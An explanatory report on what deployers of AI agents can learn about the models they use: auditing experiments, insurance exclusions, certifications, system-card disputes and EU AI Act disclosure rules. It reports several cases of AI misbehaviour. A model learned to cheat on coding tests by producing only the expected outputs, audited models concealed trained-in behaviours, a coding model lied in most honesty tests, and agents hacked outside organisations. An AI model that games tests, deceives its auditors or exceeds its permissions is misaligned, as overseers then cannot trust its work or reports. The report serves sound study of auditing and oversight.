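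The agent identified the behaviour in 35.5 per cent of attempts using ordinary conversation alone. The best tool raised this to 58 per cent without access to the target's internals. It used a second AI model to write many varied pieces of text for the target to continue. Tools that read or altered the target's internal activity helped a little with the models that were easiest to audit and slightly hurt with those that had the strongest training against confession. One of them, which pushed the target towards honesty, cut the success rate to 22.3 per cent. The targets often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

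This is evidence against the idea that auditors with deeper access find more, but it doesn't show that a deployer has all the access it needs. The three best tools changed the usual format of a conversation, for example by writing the start of the target's reply, and commercial interfaces often do not allow this. All the models in the main experiment came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and a more capable one might make better use of internal evidence. On the models that were hardest to audit, no tool of either kind improved on ordinary conversation by more than about two percentage points.

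In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) offer a way to reconcile these results: the value of access depends on what the auditor wants to know. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the networks' size, number of queries and depth of access to a model. The table gives their main results. In the last two rows, a performance score of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect detection.

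| Question for the auditor | Models audited | Benefit of seeing inside | Benefit of more queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| How differently does the model treat two groups? | 1,650 small classifiers | Error falls by 0.01 to 0.03 | Error falls by 0.04 to 0.10, if the auditing network is large enough |
| Did the developer pass off the answer to a different query as the answer to this one? | 1,500 small classifiers | Score rises from 0.5 to about 0.69 on average | Helps up to about 100 queries per model, once the auditor can see more than the answer |
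| Is the model's reply a lie? | Four open language models | One internal layer adds 0.13; each further layer adds 0.01 or less | Adds 0.17 without internal layers and 0.06 with them |

The first result makes sense because unequal treatment is a difference in outputs, so an auditor mainly needs more outputs to measure it. If the bank wants to know whether its agent refunds men and women equally often, it should send more test messages instead of asking for the weights.

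The second result suggests that access matters most when the auditor cannot trust the developer. But the researchers chose false answers that looked plausible, so it is unsurprising that an auditor who saw only the answers did no better than chance. The classifiers were also tiny, with five input features each, so the result is weak evidence about frontier models.

The lie-detection experiment used language models with up to 72 billion weights and is closer to a deployer's situation. An auditor with 100 replies and access to one internal layer scored 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 scored by an auditor with 3,000 replies and no internal access. Access to one layer therefore made up for having far fewer replies, and full access added little more. But even with full access, auditors' average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie they had not trained on, and on one kind they did no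 better than guessing.

Together, the experiments support a weaker claim than the argument makes. Outputs can reveal a good deal about frequent faults and differences in treatment. They are less reliable for detecting deception by the model or its supplier, which internal access sometimes helps to find.

### Why insurers exclude AI

Some insurers, whose business is pricing the risk of failure, have declined to price it for generative AI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Insurers move to limit AI liability as multi billion dollar risks emerge*, Mosaic Insurance told the *Financial Times* that the outputs of large language models were too unpredictable for traditional underwriting and called them "a black box". Mosaic does sell specialist cover for software that uses AI, so it does not avoid AI altogether.

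Three other insurers, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley, have asked US regulators to let them exclude AI from policies that businesses already hold, according to The Decoder's *Major insurers seek to exclude AI-related risks from corporate policies*. WR Berkley's proposed wording would rule out claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, even where AI was a minor part of a product.

In 2026 Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three of these exclusions from general liability policies, which remove cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", which includes libel. A lawyer who represents clients in insurance disputes told Jergler that more insurers were filing to use the forms, but that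 nobody yet knew how widely insurers would apply them.

An agent that misquotes a fee causes a financial loss, which these forms do not mention. The bank would instead claim on its errors-and-omissions policy, which covers mistakes in professional services. Lucas (2026), in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI*, reports that exclusions are spreading to those policies too. However, Rosanes (2026), in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered*, reports that most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, which leaves room for disputes over claims. Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) advises that cyber, property and other policies may still pay for some AI losses.

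Mosaic's reason is the only one that resembles the argument about inspection. AIG was concerned about the number of claims, telling Illinois regulators that generative AI was a far-reaching technology and that claims would probably increase. Insurers do not usually need to understand the internal workings of what they insure. They cover human drivers because they can set a price using decades of accident records. No such record exists for AI agents, and access to a model's weights would not supply one.

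The exclusions support the argument's conclusion more strongly, because they leave deployers to pay for failures themselves. Air Canada had to honour a discount that its customer-service chatbot had invented, and an uninsured bank whose agent did the same would bear the whole cost. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026) proposes policy measures to build a market for AI insurance. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* argues that insurers should promote better management of the risks instead of excluding them.

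### What else a deployer has

The weakest premise is that a deployer has only outputs and the vendor's assurances. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) works through a hypothetical incident at a firm much like the bank. A financial adviser uses a vendor's AI agent, which over several weeks steers clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes an unauthorised transaction. The cause could be poisoned training data, a false entry in the documents the agent consults, a malicious instruction hidden in a message, an update to the model or a weak check on transactions.

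The firm has the agent's instructions, its document store, its logs and a record of each action it took. It could probably use these to confirm or rule out the false document, the hidden instruction and the weak check. A regulator who saw only the agent's outputs could establish much less. If the firm ruled out all three, the remaining possible causes would be the training data and the update, and the firm would need the developer to investigate those.

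The case is hypothetical, but it shows that a deployer can learn a lot about its own system without learning anything about the model. It also shows a practical limit on inspection rights. Some of the evidence closest to the fault, such as the model's internal activity at that moment, is lost almost immediately because companies rarely store it, so a deployer that used its right to inspect a month later might be too late to see it.

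A deployer can also watch the agent at work. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often observe behaviour that may not appear in controlled tests. The bank can learn about this behaviour from its customers' complaints.

### Control without seeing inside

A more basic objection is that seeing inside a system is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding anyone to account. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2017) argued that a program's source code may not reveal how it treated a particular person. The paper proposed using cryptography to prove that an organisation had applied the same rule to everyone, without publishing the rule. *Seeing without Knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) added that information does little for people who cannot understand it or have no power to act on it.

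The claim that seeing inside a system is not sufficient applies more strongly to frontier models than to the software these writers mainly had in mind, because weights are much harder to read than code. Their claim that it is not necessary applies less well, because a cryptographic proof could show that every customer dealt with the same model under the same instructions, but not that the model would handle an unusual complaint sensibly.

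American courts, for example, have used a system they could not inspect. COMPAS is a statistical tool that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, and its vendor kept the method secret. As Rost recounts, the Wisconsin Supreme Court could not verify the method but allowed judges to use the scores, provided that they received written warnings about the tool's limitations and did not let a score determine the sentence. Several jurisdictions have since restricted or withdrawn tools of this kind. Journalists at ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with what defendants went on to do, and found that the tool wrongly flagged Black defendants as high-risk nearly twice as often as white ones.

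So the courts could limit the tool, outsiders could find a serious fault in it, and governments could stop using it without seeing the formula. But defendants could not examine or challenge the reasoning behind their own scores. Rost rates the arrangement as adequate for correcting the system but strained for legitimacy and accountability. Rost argues that a regulator can order a shutdown without understanding how a system works, but nobody can judge whether a decision was justified without following the reasons for it.

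Authority can matter more than information. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that control requires people with the authority, independence and time to use what they know. If the bank had full access to its agent's model but no manager willing to switch off a profitable product, it would have less control than a bank that had such a manager but no access to the model.

### The medicines analogy

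Doctors prescribe paracetamol every day, although researchers still disagree about exactly how it relieves pain. People who think inspection is unnecessary can argue that medicine relies on evidence of what a drug does, often without an explanation of how it works, and that the same kind of evidence should be enough for an AI customer-service agent.

The analogy shows that an organisation need not understand a mechanism to use it safely, but not that inspection is unnecessary. A new drug reaches the doctor only after clinical trials, and regulators examine the trial data and can inspect the trial sites. When the doctor relies on the manufacturer's evidence, a regulator with legal powers has already checked it. A bank that relies on a system card has the developer's own evidence and, in some cases, comments from outside testers the developer invited.

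A trial also tests a drug for a stated use, whereas developers sell a frontier model for almost any use. According to Rost, the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 medical devices that use AI by early 2025, but none used generative AI and most were narrow systems whose performance its reviewers could assess. The FDA can also recall a device after approval. The analogy therefore works best for an AI system that has one use and a regulator, and a frontier model usually has neither.

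Supporters of inspection can accept nearly all of this. Deployers would not have to inspect models themselves if a trustworthy auditor did it for them, just as patients and doctors do not inspect drug trials. The analogy does rule out the stronger demand that someone must be able to explain how a model works before anyone may use it.

### What deployers could do with access

Most deployers could not interpret a model's weights if they had them. A bank's risk department would probably do no better than the specialised AI investigator tested by Sheshadri and colleagues, which often failed to turn internal evidence into a correct answer. One of their models had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that merely produced the expected test results. A tool for inspecting the model's internals picked up activity related to the formats of programming problems, a useful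 clue, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

This is a good reason not to demand weights, but inspection also covers training data, test logs and incident reports, which people can read without being experts in neural networks. Casper and colleagues cite researchers who examined widely used training datasets and found hateful and abusive material. They also note that an auditor who knows the results of a developer's own tests can concentrate on what those tests missed. If the bank's staff learned that the developer had never tested the model on disputed refunds, they could begin their own testing there.

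Charnock and colleagues make a similar point about the specialists who test models for dangerous abilities. They argue that information about training, safeguards and internal tests helps these evaluators interpret their results, and that more access and time would reduce both false alarms and missed dangers. They think black-box access and minimal information may be enough for a minor update, and reserve white-box access for cases such as a large jump in a model's abilities. Most deployers would gain more from the developer's records than from the model's weights.

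### Where the argument holds

The conclusion that deployers have responsibility without control is too strong, because controlling a model is different from controlling its use. The bank cannot control what the developer trained the model to do, but it decides what the agent may access and whether it runs at all. The task determines how much independent knowledge of the model the bank needs.

A bank has the least need to inspect an AI agent when limiting what the agent can do. If the bank caps refunds at £50 and requires a human to approve anything larger, it limits the damage from each mistaken refund, whatever caused the mistake. It may set the cap lower than necessary, which makes the agent less useful but no harder to control. The bank can also notice many failures from its own logs and customers' complaints, though the developer's test records would help it recognise subtler ones.

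The argument is stronger when the bank is deciding whether to use the model. The bank's own tests can measure common mistakes and differences in treatment, but they cannot rule out a rare or hidden fault. The experiments suggest that an inspector might also miss such a fault. Even so, the developer's record of failed tests would improve the forecast, and the bank cannot recreate that record.

When the agent needs correcting, the bank can switch it off without knowing why it failed. An inspection right would help the bank find out whether the fault lies in the model, but the developer would still have to fix it.

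When the bank has to answer for the outcome, the argument's premises hold for individual replies, which the bank cannot reliably explain. But inspection may not solve this, since the developer may not be able to explain them either. An organisation that owes people reasons for individual decisions therefore has good grounds not to let such a model make those decisions, whatever access the vendor offers.

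## The case that vendor disclosure is enough

If most deployers would learn more from a developer's records than from its model's weights, they may not need to see the records either, because the developer could tell them what matters. Supporters of this view point out that the developer knows the model best and tests it most. OpenAI or Anthropic can try a model on far more cases than any customer could, and hear about failures from customers in every industry. A bank using the model could repeat only a small part of that work.

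The bank also has narrower questions than a researcher. It wants to know whether the model is fit to answer customers about fees and refunds, which mistakes to expect and which safeguards to switch on. A clear summary from people who know the model may be more useful to it than raw test logs. Similarly, a company that buys payroll software is not considered negligent if it reads the manual but not the code.

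Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) point out in *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* that no single report can serve all readers, because they make different decisions and need different information. They distinguish what a company tells business customers about an AI system's risks from what it tells individual users or financial regulators. Allison-Hope and Wallace both have ties to Partnership on AI, which drafts disclosure recommendations, so they have a stake in the subject. But the distinction is fair, and most criticism of developers concerns what they publish, which may be less than they tell buyers.

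The bank still needs a reason to believe the developer, and supporters of disclosure offer two. The developer could lose customers and face lawsuits or fines if it makes a false statement. Independent auditors have also checked some of what it says, and one audit can serve thousands of customers who would otherwise each have to send their own auditors. People who demand inspection want knowledge that does not depend on the developer's honesty, but supporters of disclosure think the developer has enough reason to be honest and that checking everything again would cost more than it is worth.

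### Disclosure in confidence

The Foundation Model Transparency Index counts only what companies publish, so it understates what their customers can see. OpenAI's *Trust Portal*, a website where business customers can read compliance documents, holds an auditor's report on the company's security and privacy controls from July 2025 to June 2026. Only customers who log in can read it. The software company Salesforce also offers OpenAI's *SOC 2 Report* on its compliance website, where readers must first accept a confidentiality agreement that also binds their employer.

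A developer could explain its safety filters to a bank in confidence, without revealing them to fraudsters. However, the documents on OpenAI's portal mostly concern security and privacy. The bank would want them because its customers' messages contain account details, but they would not help it find out what went into the training data or which tests the model failed.

A large customer may be able to negotiate for more disclosure. Outsiders cannot tell how often this happens, so the claim that buyers know much more than the public is plausible but very hard to check. Confidentiality would also usually prevent the bank from showing the documents to another bank for comparison, or to a customer whom the agent had harmed.

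### What SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001 certify

SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) is a type of audit for companies that provide services to other organisations. The Journal of Accountancy describes it as a way for organisations that outsource work, as the bank does, to oversee their suppliers. An accountant examines the supplier's controls, which are its procedures and technical safeguards, such as rules on which employees can open customers' data. OpenAI has a "Type 2" report, which covers how well the controls worked over a period, not just whether they existed on a given day.

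Such an audit can cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy (U.S. Department of Labor, 2022). OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page lists all of these except processing integrity, which broadly means that a system processes data completely and accurately. Processing integrity is the subject closest to the bank's main worry, but an auditor who covered it would examine the controls on processing and would probably not check whether the model's replies were true.

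ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, requires organisations that follow it to have policies, objectives and processes for developing or using AI responsibly, and to keep improving them. According to ISO (2023), the standard provides a way to manage risks across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO, 2025) sets requirements for the bodies that certify organisations against ISO/IEC 42001.

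Anthropic (2025) described its own certificate as independent validation that it had a framework for identifying, assessing and reducing the risks of its AI systems. That is a fair description, but a company can have a good process for finding faults and still sell a model with many of them. Neither certificate covers how a model behaves, so the developer could keep both even if the bank's agent misquoted a fee every day.

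| The bank's question | Where it might find an answer |
|---|---|
| Which of the vendor's staff can read our customers' messages? | SOC 2 report |
| Does the developer have a process for assessing AI risks? | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |
| Can hidden instructions in a message hijack the model? | System card |
| How often will the agent misquote our fees? | None of these |

A customer who relies on a certificate also relies on the auditor behind it. According to Corporate Compliance Insights, a group of anonymous former customers accused Delve, a start-up that helps companies obtain SOC 2 reports, of fabricating reports for hundreds of clients. They said that 493 of the 494 reports they examined were nearly identical. TechInformed reports that Delve denied issuing fake reports and said independent licensed auditors were responsible for the final opinions. The AICPA, the professional body for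 American accountants, says on its *System and Organization Controls* page that it is looking into anonymous allegations about a compliance vendor, which it does not name.

Nothing links this affair to OpenAI's or Anthropic's certificates. But Delve's reported clients included LiteLLM, whose software connects companies' applications to AI models. LiteLLM has since said it will seek new certification. A product built on a frontier model may depend on several small suppliers like LiteLLM, and a busy procurement team would probably accept their certificates without asking who did the audits.

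### The GovAI Coalition's FactSheet

The best evidence on what vendors tell buyers comes from local government in the United States. The GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote the AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open-ended questions for companies that want to sell AI to its members. Hundreds of vendors have used it. In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected 39 completed forms, and two researchers scored each from 1 to 3 on how much it disclosed about various topics. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

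Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 forms earning the top mark. Twenty-two forms earned the lowest mark on training data. One vendor wrote that it had collected its data "with proprietary methods", and another that it had used "tens of thousands of images". Twenty-one forms contained no performance results, although 18 of those mentioned a measure such as accuracy. One vendor claimed 90 per cent accuracy in internal testing but did not describe the test. None of the reported results came from a public dataset, so buyers had little basis for comparing products.

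These results count against the argument that vendors are best placed to disclose whether a product is fit for use. Fitness depends on a product's purpose and performance, and more than half of the vendors gave no evidence about performance.

One reason is that many vendors treated the form as advertising. The Coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms, so a FactSheet may be the first thing a customer sees about a product, and one vendor told the researchers it wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. In the section on performance, some vendors reported the time their product saved. One said it cut the time spent writing reports by 70 to 90 per cent, which is useful for an agency to know but doesn't show how many of the reports contain mistakes. Some buyers were happy with this, including a finance specialist in one city's government who didn't care how the technology worked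 as long as it solved the problem. The Coalition mainly checks that forms are complete, and leaves members to judge whether the answers are accurate.

Vendors also feared that competitors would read their answers. One pointed out that anything a company tells a government agency may become public under freedom-of-information laws. This supports the case for confidential disclosure, because a private bank is not subject to those laws and so might get franker answers than a city.

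Kuehnert and colleagues argue that the forms can start a useful conversation even when the answers are poor. One vendor, asked about the conditions in which its product worked badly, replied that outcomes "totally depend on the use case". That avoids the question, but an agency could respond by describing its own use and asking for results from a similar customer. A privacy specialist at another agency recalled a vendor that gave imperfect but honest answers because it trusted the agency not to use them against it.

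This argument supports the FactSheet well but does little to show that disclosure is enough. If the form only starts a conversation, the buyer has to evaluate the product in some other way. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend combining the forms with independent audits, pilot projects and tests. They volunteered with the Coalition and discussed their findings with its members, which would more likely have softened their criticism than sharpened it.

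The study is a poor guide to what frontier developers disclose. The vendors interviewed had at most 200 employees and mostly sold specialised products, such as software for evaluating proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic publish hundreds of test results, so they avoid the most common failing of the forms. But many deployers use frontier models through small vendors like these. Several vendors said they could not answer questions about training data because they had built their products on a model such as GPT-4 and knew nothing about its data.

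### Late and missing safety reports

Frontier developers write fuller reports than these vendors, but customers have sometimes had to wait for them. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google and other developers promised to report publicly on their models' abilities and risks. Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* that Google then released a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a system card, and published a six-page card three weeks later. A longer report followed in late June.

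In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter that accused Google of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, had examined its models. It had earlier called the charge of reneging "inaccurate", according to Fortune, and said a detailed report would come with the final version. The dispute is partly about whether a preview counts as a release. For a deployer it surely does, because a preview can give customers wrong answers.

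Some models came with no safety report. OpenAI did not publish one for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" because o3 and o4-mini outperformed it. That reasoning makes sense if a report is meant to warn the world about new dangers, but a bank using GPT-4.1 needs to know how it fails whether or not OpenAI has a stronger model. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI had released Grok 4 without publishing any safety tests and did not respond when asked whether a system card existed.

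In other cases the developer published its safety rules and then appeared to break them. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes several examples collected by the Midas Project, a campaign group that monitors AI companies. In August 2025 xAI committed not to deploy any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9 per cent of the time. Drew also reported the violation in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI replied that the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding.

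In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that this rating should have triggered safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI called the wording of its framework "ambiguous" and said the safeguards were necessary only for a model that could also work independently for long periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex could not do this, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure the ability.

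The same month, Google updated the Deep Think mode of Gemini 3, which then scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. When the Midas Project asked about new risk tests, Google first said that the tests of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, and later that additional tests had confirmed the update was safe. A week afterwards, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher suspects from the timing that Deep Think users had been running this newer model all along.

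Disclosure helped here, because critics could spot these discrepancies only by comparing what the companies had published with what they did. xAI's rule was the easiest to check because it contained a number. But in every case the developer judged its own compliance, and nobody outside the company could delay the release while the developer and its critics argued.

### Reputation, liability and corrected scores

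Public criticism may have changed Google's behaviour. Google published a separate report on severe risks, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report*, in November 2025, after the complaints about Gemini 2.5 Pro, though it may have planned to do so anyway.

However, reputation works only if someone finds the problem, and that can take a long time. In 2025 Meta denied inflating Llama 4's published scores, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later admitted that the company had "fudged" them (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*). By then, a company that had chosen the model for its scores might have been using it for months.

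Forlini mainly discusses the launch of GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2 per cent. OpenAI changed it to 2 per cent within about three hours, then back to 4.2 by the next evening. It explained that most test results vary by a few percentage points, depending on the exact version of the model, the software around it and the run, and that it had changed the numbers to give its best estimate. But a few points could halve or nearly double a rate of about four per cent.

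Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of questions in the hallucination test. If OpenAI used 500 questions, a measured rate of 4.2 per cent would be consistent with a true rate of about 2.5 to 6 per cent. With 10,000 questions, the range would shrink to between 3.8 and 4.6 per cent. A drop to 2 per cent could therefore be mostly chance in a small test but not in a large one, and readers of the card could not tell how large the test was.

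The changes show little sign of bad faith. OpenAI reversed several of them, and others raised the scores of Anthropic's models. But the public found out about them only because an internet archive had saved successive copies of the page.

The threat of legal action is a stronger incentive than embarrassment, at least for outright falsehoods. California's SB 53, for example, prohibits large developers from making misleading statements about whether they follow their own safety frameworks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The law applies to catastrophic risks, so it would not help a bank whose vendor had exaggerated how well its agent handles fees. Liability is also less effective against omissions, because a vendor that promises "high accuracy" without giving a figure has said little that a court could find false.

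A developer may face the most pressure before it writes anything down. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original safety framework, said it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because the opposite finding could have forced the company to slow down. Gallagher adds that Karnofsky did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions as a result. He may well be right, but customers reading a system card would have trouble telling whether commercial pressure had influenced the company's decisions.

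### Developers' tests and the deployer's setting

Even an honest and complete system card covers the developer's tests, not the bank's own setting, and its results can overstate or understate the errors the bank will see. In its card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI warns that the error rates on some safety tests do not represent average use, because it built those tests around conversations that its existing models had handled badly. The bank should expect fewer errors of that kind than the card reports.

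Ability scores tend to be too flattering. OpenAI noted in its announcement of GPT-6 Astra that the scores were the highest at any level of effort, meaning how much reasoning the model does before it answers. A bank with a million messages a year may well choose a cheaper setting. Scores also depend on the tools around the model. According to Forlini, the creators of the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 found that Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a powerful set of tools and 63 per cent with the standard set. The bank's agent would have different tools from either.

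Differences in testing also make it hard to choose between vendors. Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, observe that developers often test different things, and that even when two report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions, tools or settings. A bank choosing between Claude and GPT would find few numbers in their model cards that it could safely compare.

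Disclosure works much better for facts about the product. OpenAI told customers in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) that ChatGPT had moved to a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol while Codex, the company's coding tool, still ran the July version. Deployers need to know which version each product runs. Only the developer knows this for certain, and it can tell them in one sentence.

### What vendors cannot see

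Vendors may know little about how customers use their models, which limits what they can disclose. On 28 February 2026, the first day of an American bombing campaign, a missile strike killed an estimated 120 children at a school in Minab, Iran. The US military was using Maven Smart System, a platform built by the software company Palantir that runs Claude alongside other AI tools, to help choose targets.

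In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, because the company had no access to that information. He also said he thought the military had followed Anthropic's principle that a human makes the final decision. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) points out that the statements are hard to reconcile, since he cannot know whether the military followed the principle without knowing how it used the model.

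A secret military system is an extreme case, and developers can see more of what their other customers do. Allison-Hope and Wallace describe a report of September 2026 in which Anthropic listed misuse it had detected and disrupted, including a surveillance system in Mali that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. But many businesses want their vendor to see less. OpenAI promises not to train its models on business customers' data by default, and offers them extra control over how long it keeps the data. The bank would insist on terms like these to protect its own customers' privacy, even though those terms make it harder for the vendor to notice when the agent goes wrong.

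The vendor could not recognise many of the agent's failures at the bank even if it read every message. To check a reply about an overdraft fee, it would need the bank's current prices and the customer's account details, and it has neither. If the agent starts quoting last year's fee, a customer will probably complain to the bank, which will then tell the vendor.

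## What laws and contracts entitle a deployer to see

Vendors decide most of what they tell their customers, and they can change what they disclose. A legal or contractual right to information puts a deployer in a stronger position, but few such rights exist. EU law entitles firms that build on a model to a short description of it. EU financial regulation requires banks and insurers to secure a right to inspect the suppliers of their most important services. Vendors' contracts add audit reports, some notice of changes and a little compensation. American law mostly requires disclosure to the public and the government. None of these clearly entitles a deployer to see a model's weights, its training data or the developer's record of failed tests.

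A deployer's rights depend on where it operates. Suppose the bank has a subsidiary in Dublin that uses the agent to answer customers there and has to follow EU law.

### What the AI Act requires developers to tell other firms

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, regulates general-purpose models separately from the AI systems that companies build with them. The European Commission's *Article 53*, a web page with the text as amended in July 2026, sets out what a model's developer must disclose and to whom. Developers must publish a summary of the content they used for training. On request, they must give regulators technical documentation, including their test results. They must also give firms that intend to build the model into an AI system enough information for "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, though developers may protect their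 trade secrets.

The Act calls a firm in the last group a "downstream provider", and the bank has rights under Article 53 only if it is one. A provider of an AI system is an organisation that develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The bank probably qualifies, because it bought access to a model, wrote the agent's instructions and connected the agent to its accounts. If it had bought a finished agent from a software company, as many organisations do, that company would be the downstream provider and the bank would be only a deployer, with no claim on the developer under Article 53.

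*Annex XII* of the EU AI Act lists the minimum information a downstream provider must receive. It includes the model's intended tasks, the acceptable use rules, the number of parameters, the format and maximum size of inputs, and the type and source of the training data. The list does not include test results or known weaknesses.

Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the Code, and its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show in another way that it meets the transparency rules.

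The Code comes with a template, the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which marks each item as intended for downstream providers, regulators or both.

| Subject | What downstream providers receive | What the AI Office, the EU's regulator for these models, can request |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | A range, of which the highest is "more than a trillion parameters" | The number, to two significant figures |
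| Sources of training data | Ticked boxes, such as web crawling or user data | How the developer obtained and selected the data |
| Content of training data | Whether it is text, images, audio or video, and how the developer cleaned it | Its subjects, regions and languages, its quantity, and any checks for bias |
| Training process | Nothing | The main steps and the reasons for important choices |
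| Computing power and energy | Nothing | Both, with the method of measurement |
| Intended or prohibited uses | About 200 words | The same |
| Test results | No field | No field |

This is more than Anthropic, Google or OpenAI publish about their data, but the bank still cannot learn from it whether the training data included complaints like those its customers make. The closest field covers the subjects of the data, with "healthcare, science, law" as examples, and only regulators can see it. Even they may get just a paragraph, since the recommended length is 200 words. The gap on test results is less serious for regulators than for the bank, which has no similar right to them. Article 53 entitles regulators to the results anyway, and developers of the most advanced models have further duties to document their tests.

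The form also requires slightly less detail than the law. Annex XII calls for the number of parameters, while the form accepts a range. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so a downstream provider could ask for the exact number, but it would learn almost nothing useful about how its agent will behave.

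The bank could make better use of the Code by asking further questions. Signatories promise to give downstream providers additional information they need to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limitations, or to comply with the Act. They must publish contact details for these requests and, except in unusual circumstances, answer within 14 days. The bank could ask which customer-service tasks the model did badly on in the developer's tests, or whether anyone tested it on disputed refunds. The developer could reply that the bank does not need the answer or that it is a trade secret, and it is not yet clear how often the Commission would accept those reasons.

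Signatories must also keep each version of their documentation for ten years after a model goes on sale, which should help regulators investigate old failures. Downstream providers are entitled only to the latest version, so the bank should save every copy it receives.

### How the EU enforces these rules

If a developer refuses to supply the information, the bank can complain to the European Commission. The Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) asks complainants to explain why they count as downstream providers and to include enough information for officials to assess the alleged breach. Complaints are not anonymous, and although the Commission promises confidentiality, a bank whose customer service depends on the developer might still hesitate to report it. Only downstream providers can use the channel, which excludes organisations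 that bought a finished product.

The Commission has had the power to act on such complaints since 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Developers that break the rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or have the developer withdraw it. But in a published answer about these powers, the Commission describes technical discussions with developers as its "first tool of choice", so the bank should not expect a quick penalty.

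Enforcement has started with requests for information. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU and saw the process at first hand, dates the first requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, gives the date as 1 September and reports that more than 30 companies received questions about safety, security and copyright. In October the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a developer's tests. None of these matters concerns what developers tell the firms that build on their models.

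A bank that uses an older model may have to wait, because the European Union's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* gives developers until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before 2 August 2025. Those models include Claude 4 and o3.

The Act gives the right to inspect models to the European Commission, not to deployers. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August 2026, lets officials demand access to a model's weights, its source code and the computers that run it. They can ask for as much access as the developer's staff have, or more. Officials can make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what they are testing. Independent experts may do the work, and the Commission must consider whether those experts have had contracts with AI developers in the previous year.

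Strict confidentiality rules cover these inspectors' findings, so the bank may never learn the details. If its own complaint led to formal proceedings, the Commission would have to let the bank comment before dropping the case. Otherwise the bank would benefit only indirectly, if the Commission made a developer fix a problem or take a model off the market.

### Deployers' own duties and the postponement

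EU law also puts duties on the companies that build and use AI systems, which they must meet with whatever information they have. Since August 2026, companies have had to make sure customers know when they are dealing with an AI system (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The bank can do this by adding a sentence to its agent's greeting. Deployers must also take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a package of amendments to the AI Act, introduced this duty in place of a stronger one to ensure a sufficient level of knowledge.

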